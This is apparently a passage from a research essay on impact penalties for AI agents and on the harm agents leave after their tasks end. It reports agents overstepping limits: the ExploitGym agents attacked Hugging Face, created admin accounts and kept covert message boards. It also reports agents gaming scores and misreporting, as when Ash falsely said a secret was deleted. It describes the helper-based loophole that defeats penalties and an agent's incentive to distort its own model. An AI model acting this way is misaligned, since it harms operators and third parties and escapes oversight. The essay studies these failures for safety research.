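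Inaction rollouts can also penalize an agent for harm that it would have prevented. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but no further actions, so the agent can't prepare to land. They argue for developing other rollout policies, such as using the agent's current policy.

The same problem arises when the agent takes the pump apart at step 6 to reassemble it at step 7. In an inaction rollout, the building is left without water, while in a rollout of the agent's current policy, the agent puts the pump back together. The inaction rollout estimates the damage if an operator stops the agent now, and the current-policy rollout estimates the damage if nobody does, so a designer could weight the two by the chance of an interruption. If a building without water counts as a loss of 20 and the chance of an interruption is 2%, the penalty for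 taking the pump apart would be 0.4.

A current-policy rollout would also help with the front door that lets in the wind, because the agent would be penalized for the vase only if it was going to leave the door open. But the simulation has to use the policy the agent will really follow. Otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by planning to close the door and then leaving it open.

### How far ahead can a simulation see?

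Naiff and Goel point out that designers have to make the simulated window long enough to include delayed effects. The school's roof beams took eight years to rot, or about 2,900 daily steps. With a discount factor of 0.996 per day, harm that far away would have less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight of immediate harm. To give it half the weight of immediate harm, the designer would need a discount factor of about 0.99976. The simulation would also have to be accurate about years of other events.

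An agent could instead choose a whole sequence of actions and be penalized for their combined effect at the end of a time window. Naiff and Goel think this would usefully encourage it to undo temporary changes, such as by closing a door it had opened. But over a long window, the agent might also undo changes that people had come to rely on. For example, it might remove a footbridge it had built years earlier, after families had chosen a school across the river. The agent would still not be penalized for harm that occurs after the window ends.

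Longer simulations also run into chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger could change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Lindner and colleagues explain that in such a world, every action looks very different from doing nothing. A high penalty then keeps the agent from acting at all, while a penalty low enough to let it act may also let it do serious damage, because the measure can't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

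Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can trace more of each action's consequences. A coarser description of the world may not help either, since it would still include the weather.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose a designer runs 10,000 simulations in which the pump operates and 10,000 in which it doesn't, varying the small disturbances across simulations. If a hurricane hits the city in 500 simulations of each set, the pump has not changed the risk and the agent incurs no penalty. If a hurricane hits in 900 simulations with the pump operating and 500 without, the agent is penalized. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

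This approach depends on which probabilities the designer compares. A leak that gives each of a million people an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying will kill ten people on average. A measure that compared each person's risk separately and ignored small changes as noise would miss all ten deaths, so it would also have to track the expected total number of deaths.

A rollout can't reveal a harm that its model leaves out. If the model of the pump doesn't include corrosion, the pump will still look perfect after a thousand simulated steps. Naiff and Goel add that as an agent learns more, its idea of a small impact may drift away from what people mean by one. The agent also has an incentive to alter its own model to predict little impact. They think this incentive is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also free the agent to pursue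 its goals in the real world.

They found little research on either problem. They suggest, among other things, training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact and leaving the agent's own model unchanged. But they warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

Designers can also correct a penalty as harm comes to light. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) can guarantee this kind of correction only when there is a limit to how late reports of harm arrive, and they consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

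### Whose abilities does the penalty measure?

A rollout can give an episode-bounded agent a reason to leave something running after its episode. A program that kept the simulated gauges at zero until step 15 would reduce the agent's penalty at step 10. The program might do the missing maintenance, which the owner would welcome, or it might only reset the gauges.

Whether a penalty covers what such a program does depends on what the penalty measures. Attainable utility preservation counts only changes in how well *the agent* could do on the auxiliary goals, not in how well anyone else could.

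Suppose the agent could earn 10 for a full tank, 6 for a quiet pump room and 4 for a dry floor. It then builds a powerful helper. If the helper obeys, the agent could use it to earn 15, 6 and 8. The changes add up to 9, so the agent receives a penalty. If the helper takes no orders and stays out of the agent's way, the agent can still earn only 10, 6 and 4. It receives no penalty, even though the helper could flood the building.

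The agent can therefore avoid the penalty only by giving up some control over the helper. The penalty discourages helpers that take the agent's orders but not helpers that take no one's orders, which is the opposite of what an operator would want.

### Which penalties a helper can defeat

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, examined this loophole for different baselines and measures. His results without rollouts were roughly these:

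| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | A helper defeats it | It still works |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | A helper defeats it | It still works |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | A helper defeats it | A helper mostly defeats it |

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent gets no penalty for a step on which it does nothing. Once a helper agent it built is running, it can therefore stay idle and avoid any penalty, whatever the helper does. The agent could still be penalized while building the helper, but Armstrong found cases where it could avoid that too.

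The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent never acted and the helper never existed. A measure of the world's state therefore includes whatever the helper changes. A penalty for lost abilities also works, because it applies if building the helper leaves the agent less able to reach its auxiliary goals.

A penalty for gained abilities is much weaker when the agent has a helper. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from gaining certain abilities, but the helper can gain them, and the penalty only discourages the helper from using them.

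Armstrong concludes that helpers weaken attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit the agent's power, more than they weaken relative reachability, which was meant to keep many states within the agent's reach. But Naiff and Goel add that a sufficiently powerful agent can do great damage and still reach most states, so letting it gain power also weakens relative reachability.

Rollouts restore some protection under the stepwise baseline. Armstrong first considers a helper that behaves well as long as the agent follows the policy used in the simulation, and does as it likes otherwise. Such a helper defeats the penalty if the agent's real behaviour differs from the simulated policy. But if the agent is idle in both the simulation and reality, the helper can't tell the two apart, and the penalty works much as it would with the inaction baseline. The same is true if the rollout uses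 the agent's real policy, so the remedy Lindner and colleagues proposed for the jump would also help here.

A single charge for the final state avoids the stepwise problem altogether, because it has to use one of the other baselines.

An agent can exploit the same loophole without building anything. Suppose it would be penalized for becoming able to enter a records room. It could first disable its ability to turn towards the door and then walk past without a penalty. Armstrong describes this as the general problem, because an agent can reduce any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself.

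Armstrong worked out these cases by hand in a small gridworld, with some supporting mathematics, and did not train an agent to find them. The cases show that the loophole exists, but not how often a real agent would use it. A larger set of auxiliary goals would make the loophole harder to exploit, since the helper would have to leave the agent's prospects unchanged on all of them. But the agent would still benefit if the helper only reduced the penalty.

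### Two agents that back each other up

An inaction baseline can also fail when two agents share a job. Suppose two agents each drain 50 units of water from a marsh that holds 100, and each would finish the job alone if the other stopped. If either had done nothing, the other would have drained the whole marsh. Measured against that baseline, each agent's impact is zero, although together they removed all the water. This happens even when the penalty measures the state of the world.

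An agent that builds its own backup still faces the penalty at first, because the inaction baseline starts before the backup existed, and without the backup nobody would have drained the marsh. But if the baseline restarts with every episode, the next baseline includes the backup, so the agent can then escape the penalty. An episode-bounded agent has no reason to build a backup for that purpose, but it might build one to finish its current job, and operators often install backups themselves.

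*High impact from low impact* proposes using two low-impact AIs to save the Earth from an asteroid, which is too large an effect for one such AI alone. Together, the two are meant to aim a laser successfully at the asteroid.

To prevent pairs of agents from doing harm in this way, designers could penalize the group for its combined effect, comparing the drained marsh with one that neither agent had touched. They would then have to divide a penalty of 100 between the agents. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each agent adds to the penalty over every order in which the agents could join the job. Here the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each agent's share is 50.

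Designers would still need to know which agents to include, and the number of possible groups doubles with each new agent, reaching more than a million for 20 agents. An agent could also cut its own share from 100 to 10 by making nine backups, unless their shares also counted against it.

### Measures that leave the agent out

The most direct reply to Armstrong's results is to use a measure that doesn't refer to the agent's abilities. The billions of features that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) would provide one. The AI estimates these features, so nobody has to measure them precisely. Each added feature makes it harder to find a harmful plan that the measure misses. Naiff and Goel agree that this kind of measure counts a change the same whether the agent or a helper caused it.

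But such a measure doesn't penalize a helper's power until the helper uses it. An idle program that could open every valve in the building might change none of the features at step 10. A rollout would detect the program if the model included it and it acted within the simulated window.

In the discussion of Armstrong's 2020 post, one commenter considered removing the comparison with inaction from Turner and colleagues' formula. The agent would then be penalized for any high level of ability, including ability that came from people around it, so it would have a reason to stop those people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. The commenter attributed this problem to the penalty not distinguishing between a helper and a human.

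The same commenter doubted that simple measures would be enough in complicated environments. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, responsibility depends on Carl's age and many other things, and a robust penalty might need similar detail. Another commenter, who had written a series of posts on impact, replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The gridworld experiments by Turner and Krakovna don't settle this disagreement, because no agent in them could build another agent.

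### What a successful penalty would have to show

To work, a penalty would have to be about as large for a given harm whether the agent caused it directly or through something else. Delaying the harm should not reduce the penalty by more than the designer intended. When several agents acted together, their penalties would have to add up to at least the harm they did as a group.

Researchers could test this with a version of the pump example. They would train agents with the penalty and give them several ways to avoid maintenance: skipping it openly, using the sealant, building a helper that takes no orders, or persuading an operator that the pump doesn't need it. The wear would appear at times the agents couldn't predict, sometimes after the end of the rollout. The penalty would pass if capable agents kept the pump running and maintained it in every version of the test. The test has to require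 running the pump because an agent that never switched it on would cause no wear.

The researchers would then need to repeat the test with agents that had learned more about the pump, and with a kind of wear the model left out. A rollout can't show that wear, so the agents would maintain the pump only if the penalty also covered something the model includes, such as missed maintenance.

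## Do agents in use leave harm behind, and is the episode boundary the cause?

The pump agent leaves wear behind because its objective stops at step 10. An agent in an office can leave a script running for other reasons, such as having no instruction about when to end it, using software that offers no way to end it, or making a mistake. The script looks the same on the server in every case, so finding one is weak evidence that the episode boundary was the cause.

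The boundary also acts less directly on a language model than on the pump agent. Developers usually reward a model during training, on tasks that end when a grader scores them, and not while it works for a customer. If leftovers never affected a score, training gave the model no reason to avoid them, and it may still leave them when customers use it.

### Scripts that nobody told to stop

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, a chat account, a command line and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. The agents could schedule jobs and rewrite their own instructions, but scheduled jobs often failed to start, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

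One tester tried to draw the agents into endless loops. The tester asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped. The tester then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file, and to keep checking whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a condition for ending. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

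The tester also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The researchers got the idea for this test from an accidental exchange between agents. The agents' owner panicked and took Flux down, then learned that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more. The user did this in the accidental exchange, not in the nine-day one, which the tester set up on purpose.

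Ash was given two file-checking jobs. It stopped when the request included a stopping condition, but when the request had none, it left two scripts running. This suggests that the vague request was at least part of the cause, although a careful assistant would have asked how long to keep monitoring. Missing tools can't explain the failure, because Ash could have killed both scripts from its command line.

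Ash also foresaw the trouble and did nothing about it, like the pump agent. We would expect this from either a model whose training never penalised what it left behind or a model that took the tester at their word. One agent and two requests are too few to tell which explanation is right. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often they do.

The episode boundary does not explain the nine-day exchange well. Neither agent had a deadline at which to drop anything. Flux's scheduled job also followed fairly naturally from an instruction to reply whenever Ash posted.

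Another of their cases did result from a missing tool. A tester asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the tester's approval, Ash instead reset its local email setup, which cut off its own access, and then reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the provider's mailbox. A working delete command would probably have prevented both the damage and the false report.

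### When the stop button leaves the command running

Faults in the surrounding software can also leave processes running, whatever the model does. The 2025 forum report *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to run a command that waits for 300 seconds, then pressed the stop button. The agent stopped, but the command kept running, detached from the editor.

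This small test isolates the cause well because the agent had done exactly what the user asked, and the user stopped it before it could do anything else. No change to the model's training could have ended the command, so the editor has to end it.

Other users have reported similar problems. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Possible memory leak with test command?* describes a known issue in which the agent's background processes don't shut down properly after a session, and advises the user to quit them by hand. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* that finished tests still appeared as running and that the cancel button had no visible effect.

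These are individual complaints, and the companies may have fixed the faults since. But a count that blames the model for every leftover process will be wrong.

### Code that passes its tests and costs more later

Software also offers a closer match to the worn pump. A coding agent typically finishes when its code passes the tests or when a person merges its *pull request* (a proposed change to a project). Clumsy code may cause no problems until somebody has to extend it.

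In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents extend their own earlier code. They wrote 36 programming problems with 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but not the earlier conversation. It never saw the tests or the later specifications.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches program files. The first version has to handle only Python. An agent can write Python's rules straight into the search function, which is quick and passes the tests. But the second stage adds two more languages and the fifth adds another three, and the agent has to rewrite the function each time.

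The study measured two kinds of decay: *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex, and *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-run Python projects, which decayed less often and by less.

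Orlanski and colleagues also asked the agents for good code. This reduced verbosity at the start by up to about a third, but the code then got worse just as fast. It also raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and slightly reduced the share of correct solutions. Vague requests therefore seem to explain part of the code's initial poor quality but not its decline.

That doesn't show that the episode boundary is the cause. Even an agent that cared about the whole project would have had to guess the next specification. Plain error also played a large part, since the best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

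#### What happens in real projects

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) looked for later harms in 182 open-source projects. They tracked the lines of code that agents and people added between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded which later changes altered or removed them.

Overall, agent-written lines fared about as well as human-written ones, but bug fixes altered 4.0% of the agents' lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of the human ones. People made more than half of the bug fixes to the agents' code. When agents had written a larger share of a project, a larger share of the following month's changes were corrections. An agent-written share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8% higher odds that any given change was a correction.

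Other studies suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found agents' pull requests slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agent-written files were changed less often, but couldn't rule out that this was because few people used them or because people found them hard to understand.

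Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure upkeep. *Will It Survive?* (2026) points out that the studies follow different units of code over different periods and classify changes differently, but it didn't test how much this affects the results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the same code from an agent called Devin lasted longer than human code by one measure but was modified sooner by another. Results also vary widely between projects. In one, later changes altered 17.2% of the lines written under human supervision and 93.2% of those written by humans alone. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%.

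The studies agree more closely that people do much of the later work on agents' code. People made almost nine in ten of the later changes in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, and about 83% in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*. The agents' share of bug fixes was higher in Xia and Miller's data, at close to half, but they counted altered lines instead of separate changes.

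None of this shows that the episode boundary causes the extra repairs, and two findings suggest that other things matter more. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures, agents differed more from one another than from people. A reward that stops when the task ends presumably applies to all of them, so it can't explain the differences between them. Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed relatively more upkeep in projects that merged more changes without review, which suggests that the upkeep an agent leaves behind depends partly on whether anyone checks its work.

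### What a revert rate leaves out

One company's records look more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% were labelled as AI-written. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

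But reverts can fall as a share of changes while rising in number. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and their pull requests by a factor of 1.8. A team that used to make 1,000 changes a year, including 10 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 14. Its revert rate would drop from 1% to about 0.8%, but it would have four more failures to undo.

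A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to one change and remove that change without breaking anything built on top of it. This is feasible when a button stops responding the next morning, but rarely when a function has become slightly harder to extend each month. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and how easy the code is to maintain. Xia and Miller's results show how reverts can miss defects, since the same data that showed the extra bug fixes showed no significant difference in reverts between agents' code and human code.

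The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. It is little evidence against a gradual decline. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. If the code proves hard to maintain, fewer people will have looked at it before it was merged.

The company's target also had an end point, because it counted merged pull requests and problems after the merge didn't lower a developer's score. If problems do appear later, they may come from developers trying to raise their scores rather than from the model's training.

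### What one run left for the next

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. Each agent had its own task and a limited budget, so each run was close to a textbook episode. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several things that outlasted the agents that made them.

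The messages were the simplest example of this. A technical reset could return an agent to an earlier state and wipe its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the message board.

Agents also handed over work. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes so that the newcomer could continue. The newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

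Some agents left triggers that fired when the agents submitted their answers. These triggers sent information about the scoring system to the board after the agents had stopped running. A trigger like this is a simple subagent that starts when its creator is switched off.

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped abruptly. According to OpenAI, agents in a separate run a week later, using a different model, found material that the earlier runs had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and rebuild a compromised group of computers.

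Even a thorough clean-up of the files might not have stopped agents from leaving messages. OpenAI had replaced the store with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased an earlier message board, but agents were leaving messages again two days later. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while such boards existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced this kind of improvised communication. The model kept the habit after the messages were erased, and an inspector who penalized each agent for the files it left would have missed that.

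#### Why the agents left so much behind

The instructions told agents to use one specified weakness in each target program and warned that other approaches would fail, so a vague request doesn't explain these leftovers. Plain error wasn't the main cause either, because agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Missing tools may have played a small part. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board but never saw one succeed, so even an agent that wanted to clean up would have struggled to do so.

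The agents' wish for a good score does explain how the trouble began. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises have not been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly, so they looked for a way to cheat before their run ended.

The episode boundary explains much less of what agents left for others. An agent that valued only its own score would gain nothing from a trigger that reported back after the agent had stopped. It also would not volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin its own run, as some agents did to produce information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its answer in a forbidden way. An agent that believed this would not expect helping to lower its score,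 and an episode-bounded agent may do anything that doesn't lower its score. But METR also describes a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI suspects that the improvised message boards came from training agents to work together.

These agents were therefore probably not episode-bounded in the strict sense, although their tasks were. This weakens the case for relying on short tasks for protection. It also weakens the case for blaming the episode boundary, because agents that cared about nothing beyond their own run would have had less reason to leave notes, triggers and tools for the next one.

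### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies varied how the agents were rewarded in training, so their results don't show how much a missing reward contributes. Researchers could test this by training three copies of the same model, each rewarded differently, on the same office and coding jobs, using machines that carry over from one job to the next.

The *plain* copy would earn reward only for finishing each job. The *charged* copy would earn the same reward, minus a charge for every process, account or unannounced commitment it left behind without good reason. The *practised* copy would be rewarded like the plain copy on ordinary jobs, but would also do separate jobs that consisted only of finding and stopping old processes.

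The practised copy helps separate two effects of the charge, which gives the model a reason to clean up and also teaches it how. If the charged copy leaves little behind and the practised copy leaves as much as the plain one, the problem was that the model lacked a reason to clean up. If the charged and practised copies improve equally, the model mostly needed the skill.

The researchers would then give all three copies new jobs. In half of the requests, they would specify when the work should end. Half of the machines would have a reliable command that lists and stops everything the agent had started.

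| Main cause | What should reduce leftovers most |
|---|---|
| Reward that stops with the job | Training with the charge, but not practice alone |
| A vague request | A request that says when the work should end |
| Missing tools | A command that lists and stops everything the agent started |
| Plain error | Practice at cleaning up, with or without the charge |

Some of the processes should be ones the owner wants to keep. An agent that makes honest mistakes will sometimes stop the nightly backup and sometimes leave a useless script running, whereas an agent that disregards what happens after the job will mostly leave every process running.

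Cleaning up should also take more effort in some jobs than in others. If the plain copy leaves scripts running even when stopping them takes no effort, it is probably not taking them into account. If it cleans up except when that would use steps needed for the task, it is raising its own score by leaving the owner with problems later. Telling some agents how many steps remain, as the time-limits study did with its simulated robots, would show whether they make this tradeoff more often near the end.

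A similar experiment would work for code. Researchers could reward one copy for each stage of a growing program separately and another for its total score over all the stages, then test both on unfamiliar projects. If the second copy's code decayed more slowly, the boundary between stages would have been part of the cause. If both decayed at the same rate, the more likely cause would be that it is hard to design for requirements one hasn't seen.

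In both experiments, the researchers would have to come back later to inspect, on dates the agents couldn't predict, so that no copy could schedule its scripts to run after the inspection.
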